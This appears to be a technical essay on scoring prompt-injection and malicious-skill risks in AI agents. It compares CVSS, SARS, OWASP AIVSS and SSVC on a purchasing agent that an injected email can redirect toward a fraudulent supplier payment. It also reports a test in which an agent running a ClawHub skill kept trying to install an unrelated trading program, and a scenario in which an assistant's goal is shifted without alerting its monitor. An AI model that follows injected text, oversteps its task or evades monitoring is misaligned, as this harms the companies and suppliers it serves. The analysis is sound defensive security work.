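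The scoring method also affected how much the answers varied. GPT-4o at first gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings. When the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three values by one point each, so some of the measured variation came from that request. A metric with the same value for every attack may still be correct, since most of these attacks do arrive over a network, but it can't help anyone rank them.

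A deeper difficulty is that the study scores techniques, but the harm from an injected line, as with W1, depends on the tools that the agent can use. In their reply, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept that CVSS metrics vary too little when an analyst scores attacks in isolation, but argue that useful differences return when the analyst scores whole paths through a system. A later section covers how they combine the steps in a path.

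The reply works well for the purchasing agent as a whole, where an email that ends in a misfiled invoice and one that ends in a theft use the same injection but follow different paths. It helps less with W2, because a path score still needs a value for every step. Nagaraja and Bahsi take values from comparable published vulnerabilities and state their assumptions when no comparable vulnerability exists. W2 would need an assumption, so the analyst would still have to choose a cell in the table above.

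### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate score, the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), with metrics designed for instructions. SARS rates a whole skill on five dimensions, each from 0 to 3.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR) | No free text affects the tool | Text is confined to a fixed operation | Text can influence parameters or the choice of tool | Text enters the instructions unfiltered |
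| Data Gravity (DG) | Public data | Internal but not sensitive | Confidential, such as financial records | Restricted, such as private keys or payment instruments |
| Action Irreversibility (AI) | Read-only | Clear way to undo | Partial rollback only | Permanent, such as a payment |
| Blast Radius (BR) | The user's own resources | A team or other bounded group | All users of a service | Outside systems or third parties |
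| Chain Amplification (CA) | Chaining adds no danger | Marginal addition | A meaningful attack path | A force multiplier, such as running code that then persists |

The formula is a weighted sum:

SARS = 10 × (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 27

The weights add up to 9 and each dimension can reach 3, so the largest possible sum is 27. The score runs from 0 to 10 and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. Hossain and colleagues give IFR, BR and CA the larger weight because they believe scanners that read only code are least able to detect them. The weights are a design choice and do not come from data on attacks.

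The paper's average profile for skills that poison an agent's memory is 2.11, 1.56, 2.11, 2.00 and 2.11. The weighted values are 4.22, 2.34, 3.165, 4.00 and 4.22, which add up to 17.945. Dividing by 27 and multiplying by 10 gives 6.646, which rounds to the published 6.65.

Equal weights would give 6.59, and Hossain and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the ranking of skills does not depend much on the weights. That may be true of typical malicious skills, whose five values tend to rise together, but changing the weights can reverse the ranking of skills with less even values. A skill with values of 1, 3, 3, 0 and 1 scores 4.8, while one with values of 3, 0, 0, 2 and 2 scores 5.2. With equal weights, the first scores 5.3 and the second 4.7.

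Because SARS adds its dimensions, a skill can also score high when no free text can affect what the tool does. Such a skill has an IFR of 0, but with 3 on every other dimension it still scores 7.8, in the High band. A formula that multiplied ease of manipulation by harm would give it zero. SARS is closer to a measure of how much power a skill has, with points added for how easily it can be steered.

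### Scoring W2 with SARS

SARS applies to a complete skill, so this example treats W2 as one. It assumes that the sentence governs a small skill that edits supplier records, and it leaves out the payment tool for now.

The email's text reaches the model unfiltered, which gives an IFR of 3. The table would also support 2, because the text influences an account number and the decision to call a tool. But Hossain and colleagues give 3 to a similar invented skill that deletes emails according to a user's free-text request. Supplier bank details are financial records, so DG is 2. Staff can restore the old account number, so AI is 1. The purchasing team shares the records, so BR is 1. A false account number creates a clear path to a fraudulent payment, so CA is 2. The score is

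10 × (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 2 + 4) / 27 = 6.1,

which is Medium. An IFR of 2 would lower it to 5.4.

If the reviewer includes the payment, AI rises to 3 because the company may never recover the money. BR also rises to 3 because the supplier, a third party, goes unpaid. The score is then 8.7, in the High band. As with CVSS, the result depends on how far the reviewer follows the consequences. But in SARS, CA is supposed to cover what happens when the skill works with others, so a reviewer who raises AI and BR because of the payment and also keeps CA at 2 has counted the payment twice.

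### What one chaining value leaves out

Unlike the CVSS base metrics, CA lets a reviewer mark a skill as dangerous in combination even if it does little harm alone, which is the problem with W2. CVSS can reflect a chain only after an analyst has found it and written a vector for it.

However, you cannot tell from a value from 0 to 3 what the other links are. W2 gets a 2 because of edit-then-pay, but the 2 does not show that the second link is a payment tool, that the edit has to come first, or that an invoice must be due. Suppose two companies install the same record-editing skill, and only one has connected a payment tool. A judge that reads only the skill file would give both the same CA. If the company with the payment tool started holding payments for a few days after a change of bank details, the theft would become much harder, but CA would stay at 2.

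SARS also has no rule for combining several skills. A reviewer who scored W1, W2 and W3 separately might find a CA of 2 or 3 for each, but three skills that never exchange data could get the same values. Raising CA from 0 to 3 also adds only 2.2 points to the total, however large the loss at the end of the chain.

Hossain and colleagues report average CA scores between 1.80 and 2.19 for every category of malicious skill, and 1.00 for benign skills. They take this to confirm that all the malicious skills contribute to chains of attack. The averages can't show that, because they summarise a language model's opinions about what might happen, and some skills could still score much lower than an average of 1.80. The narrow range also means that CA does little to distinguish between kinds of malicious skill. Mansour Bahar and Wazan make a similar complaint about CVSS.

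### Building and checking the skill benchmarks

The benchmark paper uses 100 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, treating 78 as malicious and 22 as benign. The malicious skills fall into seven categories, ranging from command injection (27 skills) to supply-chain attacks and abuse of privileges (four each). Hossain and colleagues picked kinds of skill that users commonly install and kinds that attackers often imitate, such as automatic updaters. According to their appendix, ClawHub's review system had sorted the skills into malicious, suspicious and benign, but the main text describes all 78 as confirmed malicious.

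A language model judge first reads and rates each skill. Skills that look dangerous can then go to a second stage, in which an agent runs them in a sandbox that logs its actions. Ten skills qualified because both the judge and an existing marketplace scanner had flagged them. The runs produced 261,891 lines of logs, and the paper reports 13 findings from four skills. Six skills received a final verdict of Malicious, which required evidence from a run.

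*SkillVetBench*, the companion paper, describes a public leaderboard that held 1,299 evaluations of marketplace skills by 24 May 2026. Of these, 509 flagged the skill as vulnerable. The judge reads each skill's files without running them.

Hossain and colleagues checked the judge against the labels on the 100 skills and report that it flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the benign ones. They calculate that, with so few skills, the true miss rate could still be about 5 per cent and the false alarm rate about 15 per cent.

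They also tried four models as judge:

| Judge | Share of skills flagged | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 5.06 |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 5.57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% | 1.74 |

The best of these results is hard to reconcile with the perfect score. If Qwen2.5-32B flagged 95 per cent of all 100 skills, it flagged at least 17 benign ones. If the figure covers only the 78 malicious skills, the model missed about four. Perhaps the flag and the final verdict follow different rules, but the papers do not explain the discrepancy.

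Another problem is that *SkillVetBench* presents its detection rates as results for all 100 skills, although they match the benchmark paper's figures for command injection alone. The paper gives VirusTotal, an existing scanner, a catch rate of 33 per cent, which is 9 of 27 command injection skills. By the benchmark's counts, VirusTotal flagged 15 of all 78, or 19 per cent. The paper also gives the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, as 0.96, although a judge with no false alarms would have a precision of 1.

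These checks test whether the judge flags the right skills. They provide much less evidence about whether a given skill deserves an IFR of 2 or 3, because a malicious-or-benign label does not show the correct value. Hossain and colleagues have not tested whether the judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and they warn that a skill's author could plant text aimed at the judge. They recommend using several judges and comparing scores only when the same model produced them. The 6.1 for W2 came from applying the rubric by hand, so it cannot be reliably ranked on the leaderboard.

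The papers put the most emphasis on the differences between SARS and CVSS 4.0. They give the average CVSS score for each category, and applying the SARS formula to the average dimensions gives the corresponding SARS value.

| Category | Skills | CVSS 4.0 | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 4.54 | 6.65 |
| Command injection | 27 | 4.16 | 6.34 |
| Privilege abuse | 4 | 4.08 | 6.20 |
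| Prompt injection | 19 | 3.57 | 5.67 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 2.62 | 5.19 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 2.30 | 5.09 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1.84 | 5.11 |
| No issue | 22 | 0.00 | 1.67 |

Hossain and colleagues point to data exposure and supply-chain skills, which the judge found suspicious even though CVSS rates them Low. They argue that CVSS misses dangers that lie in instructions or in combinations of skills. The gap matters to a marketplace that blocks everything above 4.0. But the two scores rank the categories in almost the same order. Only the last two malicious categories swap places, and their SARS scores differ by 0.02. SARS mostly raises the scores. It also puts the malicious categories within a range of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.7 for CVSS, so it separates them less at the category level.

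The comparison is also unfair to CVSS in one respect, because the leaderboard's instructions to the judge fix attack vector at Network and attack complexity at Low for every skill. Attack complexity was the only CVSS metric that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found to vary much, and an analyst would use it to record that a model is hard to talk out of a rule. The same judge assigns both sets of values in the same evaluation, which may help explain why the two rankings agree so well.

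Individual skills can, however, score higher under CVSS than under SARS. Windows-control, which automates a desktop, scores 8.0 under SARS and 10.0 under CVSS. Its CVSS vector lists the skill as already under active attack, which a judge that only reads files could not have observed.

### Turning the sentence into an enforced rule

The company could have separate software check calls to the record tool instead of relying on the model's judgement. Progent, a research system from 2025, checks calls against rules before they run. Its rules name a tool, set conditions on the arguments of a call and specify what happens if the call does not meet them. A later section reports how often attacks still succeed.

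The company must first decide what "genuine" means in terms that a program can check. It could use a list of verified accounts, like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's test. Let V be the set of pairs of a supplier and an account number that finance staff have confirmed by telephone. The record tool then accepts a change only if

(supplier, account) ∈ V,

and the agent has no way to add pairs to V. The quality of the forgery no longer matters at this step, because the rule does not use the email's text. What matters is how staff fill V. If they ring the number given in the email, the outsider answers and the false account enters the list, so they need to use a number already on file.

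This rule is much easier to score. If it works, it closes W2 and breaks the chain. If it fails, a tester can describe and reproduce the fault, and a programmer can repair it. For example, the program might compare only the last four digits of the account number, in which case attack complexity depends on how hard it is to obtain an account with matching digits. If an attacker has to alter V itself, privileges required is the access needed to do so.

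The repair would lower the SARS score less. IFR would fall from 3 to 1, because the email could still start a fixed operation but could not change its logic, and W2's score would drop from 6.1 to 4.6. W2 would remain Medium unless the reviewer decided that the path to a fraudulent payment had closed and lowered CA too. With a CA of 0, the score would be 3.1.

An enforced rule protects only the route it covers. If the agent can create new suppliers as well as edit existing ones, an outsider could ask for a second record with the same company name and a different account. Hossain and colleagues saw an agent look for other routes when they tested a ClawHub skill called update, whose stated purpose is only to keep other skills current. After they asked a routine question about versions, the agent made at least 22 tool calls over about half an hour and tried to install an unrelated trading program.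 The installation failed because the agent happened to lack administrator rights, but it kept trying for another seven minutes. Many automated build systems grant those rights without a password, and the researchers think the installation would have succeeded there.

Some permissions are hard to translate into rules that software can check, because the tool call does not contain the facts they depend on. For example, "Use suppliers' contact details only to settle invoices" depends on why the details are used. The call that reads a telephone number looks the same whatever the number will be used for, so the software would have to follow the number through every later call. Checking "Do not admit liability in emails to suppliers" requires understanding what an email means. A program can check the recipient, but it cannot reliably recognise every way of admitting fault. The company could have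 a second model read each draft, but the permission would then depend on a model's interpretation again.

Exceptions are awkward too. If W2 had ended with "unless the supplier says that the matter is urgent", a program could check for the word "urgent", but a thief could include that word in a message. Checking whether a case really is urgent requires a person or another source of evidence.

Progent can also use a language model to draft rules from a user's request. This saves work, and the finished rules are applied consistently, but the draft may not match what the user wanted. If the model has already read the hostile email, it might put the outsider's account number into a rule, so the company would need to have the rules written before the agent opens its mail.

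Even a good translation changes the permission. A supplier that really had changed banks could be paid the same day under the original sentence, but under the new rule it has to wait until someone in finance makes a phone call. If those calls take a week, staff will be tempted to add accounts to V without calling.

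## The OWASP score for agent vulnerabilities

A judge that reads only a skill's files would give W2 the same SARS score whatever else the agent could do. In OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), by contrast, an assessor scores the weakness with CVSS, then raises the score according to ten features of the agent, such as how freely it acts and how powerful its tools are.

*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version on 19 March. Ken Huang wrote it with his fellow project leads Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple. OWASP published it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, after receiving more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. According to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the score for the agent, so a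 severe flaw in an agent with a low score could end up below its CVSS score. Version 0.8 adds to the CVSS score instead.

The project had not ratified version 1.0 by May 2026, according to the reference page *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. In July, the security vendor Spektion was still explaining the 0.8 formula.

### The factors and the formula

The assessor gives each of the ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

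| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for searches and questions | Natural-language prompts drive plans and tool calls |
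| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation under strict limits | Wide variation under weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
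| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes |

The ten values add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The assessor uses it to calculate an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

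AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the difference between 10 and the CVSS score, and the agent's features determine how much of that difference the uplift adds. The result is rounded to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. OWASP accepts only CVSS version 4.0 scores as inputs.

| Threat multiplier | Value | Mitigation factor | Value |
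|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the weakness | 1.00 | No mitigation, or weak | 1.00 |
| Someone has demonstrated an attack | 0.97 | Partial | 0.83 |
| No known attack | 0.50 | Strong, tested and consistently enforced | 0.67 |

By default, the assessor uses 0.97 for the threat and 1.00 for mitigation. OWASP sets the threat value close to 1 because it sees almost no gap between demonstrating an attack on an agent and using it in practice. Many of these attacks are plain sentences that anyone can copy, and attackers can use AI systems to turn a published description into a working attack.

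The argument for an uplift is that the same flaw does more damage in some settings than in others. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but which OWASP considers catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, work out what the records mean and email them to a competitor. The purchasing agent supports this argument, because the sentence in W2 would matter much less if the agent could only draft replies.

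### Goal manipulation and cascading failures

OWASP works through ten invented scenarios, one for each of its core risks for agents. In the goal manipulation scenario, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the software that monitors the assistant's behaviour. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and its impact is Low. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each get 1, and autonomy gets 0.5. The other three factors get 0, so the ten factors add up to 6.5.

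AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The finding has risen from Low to High. OWASP reads an uplift this large as a sign that the agent's setting creates more of the risk than the flaw itself does. In such cases, it advises the company to limit the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, before patching the flaw.

Two of the inputs are doubtful, however. OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but that metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else needs to act, the correct value is None and the CVSS score is 6.3. AIVSS would then be 8.6, an uplift of 2.3 instead of 5.0, so more than half of the original uplift comes from a base score that is too low. OWASP also gives self-modification a 1 because the assistant changes its own goal. Its rubric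 reserves 1 for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or run code, and a changed goal seems closer to the 0.5 for changing prompts or settings. Changing only that value to 0.5, and keeping the original CVSS score, would give an AIVSS of 6.7, which is Medium.

The cascading failures scenario starts from a higher CVSS score, 7.1. An attacker sends a crafted message to a customer service agent, which passes it to back-end agents, and those agents fail and corrupt data. Six factors score 1: autonomy, language, context, non-determinism, opacity and multi-agent. The other four score 0.5, for a sum of 8.

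AARS = (10 − 7.1) × 0.80 × 0.97 = 2.25

AIVSS = 7.1 + 2.25 = 9.35, which rounds to 9.4

The uplift is less than half as large as in the first scenario, even though the factor sum is higher, because the CVSS score leaves less room below 10.

### Scoring W2 with AIVSS

W2 has the same CVSS answers as before, which assume that only staff can request a change to a supplier record. OWASP's scenario about missing logs has the same answers, which score 5.3 in CVSS 4.0 and 4.3 in CVSS 3.1.

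The factor values below are one reasonable reading of the purchasing agent.

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It edits live records and releases payments without sign-off |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can write, but only through two narrow tools |
| Language | 1 | Sentences in the prompt and in emails drive its tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses emails and supplier records, and little else |
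| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its decisions vary, but within a fixed task |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The company logs tool calls but not the reasons for them |
| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Identity, multi-agent, self-modification | 0 | It has one account, works alone and cannot change itself |

The sum is 4.5. With the default multipliers,

AARS = (10 − 5.3) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.05

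AIVSS = 5.3 + 2.05 = 7.35, which rounds to 7.4 because the unrounded value is 7.3516.

W2 moves from Medium to High, with a score of 7.4. Each half-point on a factor changes the score by about 0.23. An assessor who rated non-determinism at 1 would get 7.6, and one who took half a point off each of two factors would get 6.9, which is back in the Medium band. If thieves were known to be using the attack already, the threat multiplier would rise to 1.00, but this would add only 0.06 and the score would still round to 7.4.

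Now suppose the company repairs W3 by making the payment tool hold payments after a change of bank details until someone has checked the new account. The chain no longer works, but W2 still scores 7.4 because its formula does not take W3 into account. The hold might justify lowering the score, either by treating W2 as partly mitigated, which gives 6.1, or by reducing the autonomy input to 0.5, which gives 7.1. OWASP does not explain when a repair to one weakness should count as mitigation for another, so assessors could reasonably disagree.

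AIVSS applies its formula to one finding at a time and has no rule for combining findings. Yet OWASP cites agents' ability to chain vulnerabilities as a reason for the uplift, and it tells assessors to consider risks that arise from combinations of agents, tools and workflows and that separate reviews miss. An assessor could write one CVSS vector for the whole chain, as FIRST permits, and put its score into the formula. If the agent and the payment tool count as one system, the entry-link reading gives 7.1 in CVSS 4.0.

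| | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS with a factor sum of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) |
| W2 | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) |
| Chain | 7.1 (High) | 8.4 (High) |

CVSS puts the theft in a higher band than either W1 or W2. After the uplift, all three are in the same band, and OWASP advises treating findings in the same band as equally urgent. The OWASP score is supposed to reflect the agent's setting, but here it makes the chain harder to distinguish from the two weaknesses in it.

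### Why scores bunch near 10

A little algebra explains the loss of contrast. Let g be the factor sum divided by 10, multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation,

AIVSS = 10 × g + (1 − g) × CVSS.

The first term depends only on the agent and the threat, so the CVSS score affects only the second. For the purchasing agent, g is 0.4365, so a difference of one point in CVSS becomes a difference of 0.56 in AIVSS. The difference is smaller still for more capable agents. The table gives results with the default multipliers.

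| Factor sum | CVSS 0.1 becomes | CVSS 5.0 becomes | CVSS 9.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

With a factor sum of 7.5, any nonzero CVSS score produces a final score of at least 7.3, so every finding is rated High or Critical. With 9.5, the value OWASP gives an agent that directs other agents, every finding is rated Critical. The formula also makes no exception for a CVSS score of 0, the score for a weakness with no impact. Under FIRST's guidance, a faulty library function that the agent never calls would score 0, but the formula would still raise that score to 7.3 in an agent with a factor sum of 7.5.

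OWASP's own scenarios bunch in the same way.

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
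| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS puts three of these in the Critical band, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP chose alarming scenarios to illustrate its worst risks, so a real company's list might include milder ones. Still, a team using AIVSS to decide what to repair first would have two groups instead of four.

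OWASP expects the uplift to reorder findings and tells companies to rank their repairs by AIVSS rather than CVSS, but the order hardly changes in its ten scenarios. Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, with a difference of 0.1 within the Critical band, and the two scenarios that tie at 9.4 under CVSS separate slightly. Supply chain and access control score 9.3 and 8.7 under CVSS but tie at 9.7 under AIVSS, and the rest keep their order.

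Larger changes are possible when the factor sums differ widely, but weaknesses within one agent may all have the same sum. The rubric's factors describe the agent, such as whether it can act without approval, and on that reading W1, W2 and W3 all get the same sum. If their threat and mitigation values are also the same, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS, because a higher CVSS score always gives a higher AIVSS score.

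OWASP's scenarios often follow another reading, in which a factor counts only if it matters to the attack. The language factor gets 0 in the supply chain scenario because the attack works through code, although the victim agent presumably takes instructions in words. On this reading, W3, a missing check in a payment tool, might have a lower sum than W2. This reading makes AIVSS more informative about single findings, but assessors would need better instructions to apply it consistently. In the impersonation scenario, some of the factors even describe the attacker's tools for faking voices and video.

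A December 2025 survey of the project's contributors provides little support for the scores. The contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three worst of the ten risks and cascading failures near the bottom, but the worked scenarios for these risks score 7.1 and 9.4 respectively. This does not refute the formula, because one scenario cannot represent a whole category. OWASP describes the survey as an external validation signal, though the respondents had helped with the project. It also treats the results as support for a weighted score, but the factor sum weights all ten factors equally.

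Because the weights are equal, a control that stops an attack may lower the score only slightly. If the company required a person to approve everything the purchasing agent did, and that person checked bank details properly, the theft would fail. Yet reducing autonomy from 1 to 0 would lower W2 only from 7.35 to 6.90 before rounding. A larger reduction would have to come from the mitigation factor.

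### Mitigation and the CVSS floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", to which the agent's features can only add. The mitigation factor breaks this floor because it multiplies the whole sum, including the CVSS part. In the tool misuse scenario, the score before mitigation is 9.92. Strong mitigation reduces it to

9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6,

far below the CVSS score of 9.4.

Reducing the score for mitigation may be reasonable, since a base score ignores a company's own defences. But the assessor's choice among three levels of mitigation limits how high any finding can score, whatever the flaw or the agent. With strong mitigation, the maximum score of 10 becomes 6.7, so no finding can be High or Critical. With partial mitigation, the maximum is 8.3, so no finding can be Critical. A finding with a low CVSS score can still end up above that score after the reduction. Strong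 mitigation lowers the goal manipulation scenario from 7.1 to 4.7, more than double its CVSS score of 2.1.

The values are provisional. OWASP set 0.67 by agreement among the framework's designers, on the reasoning that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. It plans to adjust the number when companies report how well their defences work. It also tells assessors to assume no mitigation until they can demonstrate otherwise, which prevents a company from lowering its score with a defence it has never tested.

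Strong mitigation would give W2 a score of 4.9. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to be more careful would not qualify, because nothing enforces it consistently. The list of verified accounts described earlier could qualify, but if it worked, it would close W2 altogether and no score would be needed. The mitigation factor is most useful for defences between those two, such as a filter that catches many hostile emails. However, CVSS 4.0 may already reflect the filter in its attack complexity metric. An assessor who set that metric to High because of the filter and also chose a mitigation factor of 0.83 would count the same defence twice.

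### Counting an agent's reach twice

The score can also count an agent's effect on other systems twice. OWASP tells assessors to rate a weakness's impact on subsequent systems by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated tasks and its messages to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then add points for much the same reach.

In the cascading failures scenario, the CVSS vector already includes High impact on the integrity and availability of downstream agents. OWASP then gives the multi-agent factor a 1 because the failure spreads between connected agents. Setting that factor to 0 would lower AIVSS only from 9.4 to 9.1 because the score is close to 10. In the goal manipulation scenario, the same one-point difference changes the score by 0.77.

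The rubric scores the factor by how many agents work together and how elaborately, not by whether damage can pass between them. Two groups of agents could both get a 1 even if one strictly checks every message and the other checks none. Counting both the factor and the CVSS metric would be easier to defend if the factor measured how easily damage spreads to other systems, since the CVSS metric records how badly those systems are harmed.

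Because the agent can release payments, an assessor who follows the instruction about reach and treats payments as a separate system would give W2 a High impact on that system's integrity. W2's score would then include the theft. But the scores for W1 and W2 would both include the loss that W3 makes possible, so a list of the three findings would appear to contain several thefts when the attacker has only one route.

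### Arithmetic on scores that only rank

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings but don't measure how far apart they are. It therefore advises companies never to average scores across findings and to read each score by its band. A 9.4 and a 9.7 are both Critical and deserve the same priority, while a 6.8 and a 7.2 deserve different priorities because they fall in different bands.

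This is good advice about the formula's output, but it applies to the input too. CVSS 4.0 scores come from experts' rankings, as described earlier. The formula nevertheless subtracts such a score from 10 and multiplies the difference by 0.45, which assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale.

The assumption can change which finding comes first. Suppose finding A has a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 8, and finding B has 7.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 3. With the default multipliers, A reaches 8.9 and B reaches 7.9. If the designers of CVSS had kept the experts' order but spaced the numbers differently, so that A's score was 2.0 and B's was 8.5, A would reach 8.2 and B 8.9. The recommendation would reverse even though the experts' ranking and the agents had not changed.

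Severity bands only partly solve this, since AIVSS borrows its boundaries from CVSS. In CVSS, High starts at 7.0, but scores there use most of the scale. OWASP says the two scores are not directly comparable, so a company that requires urgent repairs at a CVSS score of 7.0 should reconsider that threshold before applying it to AIVSS. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, every finding would meet it.

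Readers also can't tell from the single number how it was produced. A 7.4 could come from a serious flaw in a limited agent or a trivial one in a powerful agent, and OWASP recommends different repairs for the two. Recording the CVSS score, factor sum and multipliers is optional in the main text but required in the machine-readable report format. Requiring them is the better rule, because nobody could follow the advice about large uplifts without them.

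### Decision tables and sorted lists

The AIVSS team is also working on an approach that avoids most of this arithmetic. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a few questions to decide when to act. *What is SSVC?*, from the software vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, explains that the method rates risk to the party making the decision, so a software supplier and its customer can reach different answers about the same flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has its own version. Its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists four outcomes, from Track to Act, and five inputs, including whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

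CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft version for agents, has three inputs. Exploitation can be none, public proof of concept or active. The agentic impact level can be copilot, specialist or prime mover, in rising order of autonomy. Systemic impact, which covers the systems and processes that the agent can affect, can be contained, significant or critical. Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) or immediate.

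| Exploitation | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

The agent's level comes from twelve questions. In *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, the GitHub user ahouseholder (2025) divides them into three groups of four, because a single table for twelve questions with three answers each would need more than half a million rows. Nine of the questions match AIVSS factors. The draft leaves out the natural language factor and adds questions about goal-driven planning, the ability to verify the agent's behaviour, and its potential to deceive. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* then combines the three group results in a separate table.

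The purchasing agent is probably a specialist. Its environment is "connected" and its behaviour is "uncertain", and with those ratings the table gives specialist whether its power to act is "capable" or "high leverage". Prompt injection is a well-known method, which the draft counts as a public proof of concept. Payments are a major business function, so the systemic impact is significant. The outcome for W2 is therefore out-of-cycle. If thieves started using the attack, the outcome would change to immediate, but the AIVSS score would stay at 7.4.

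The table doesn't handle the chain any better. CERT/CC wants companies to assess the agent's level for the system as a whole, and it defines systemic impact by what the agent can affect, so W1, W2 and W3 would all get the same outcome. After the repair to W3, the agent could still affect payments, so an assessor who applied that definition literally would leave W2 at out-of-cycle. One who considered only what the attack could now achieve might change the impact to contained and the outcome to scheduled.

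The draft is also unfinished. It opened in November 2025 and was still unmerged in June 2026, with placeholder text instead of an introduction. It gives no evidence for the outcome chosen in each row. But a company that disagrees with an outcome can see the row and change it, which is easier than working out why a formula gave a score of 7.4.

*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool, replaces the formula with sorting. Users record whether each of ten AI risk factors is present in a system, absent, unclear after assessment or not yet assessed. They enter ordinary vulnerabilities with CVSS scores and link them to the factors they affect. The tool lists every pair of a vulnerability and a factor, then removes pairs where the factor is absent or the severity is zero. It ranks the rest in order of priority, first by status (present, unclear, then not assessed) and then by CVSS severity.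 It also groups the pairs into nine categories, labelled A to I, by status and severity.

The tool only compares and sorts, so it does not depend on the distance between two CVSS scores being meaningful. It sorts by status first, so a Low vulnerability linked to a confirmed factor ranks above a Critical one linked to a factor that nobody has assessed. A company that had assessed its minor systems thoroughly and neglected its payment system would find the payment system's flaws at the bottom of the list. The letters also do not follow the order of priority. Unclear factors come before unassessed ones in the list, but they have the letters G to I, while unassessed factors have D to F.

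W1, W2 and W3 are all Medium under their version 3.1 scores, which the tool accepts. If the company confirmed the relevant factors, all three would fall into category B, along with any other Medium findings. The tool can link a vulnerability to a factor but not to another vulnerability, so the list would include the theft only if someone had already found the chain and added it as a separate finding.

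## Scoring a whole attack path

An attack tree can show that one weakness supplies what another requires, which a sorted list of findings cannot. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller steps until each one is simple enough to score. In their reply to Mansour Bahar and Wazan, Nagaraja and Bahsi use such trees to turn CVSS values into a score for a whole path. Older research on computer networks assigns each step a probability instead.

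### Attack trees and attack graphs

Three connectors join the steps of a tree. Under an OR, the attacker needs only one of the steps. Under an AND, the attacker needs all of them, in any order. Under an ordered AND, often written SAND for "sequential AND", the attacker needs all of them in the order given.

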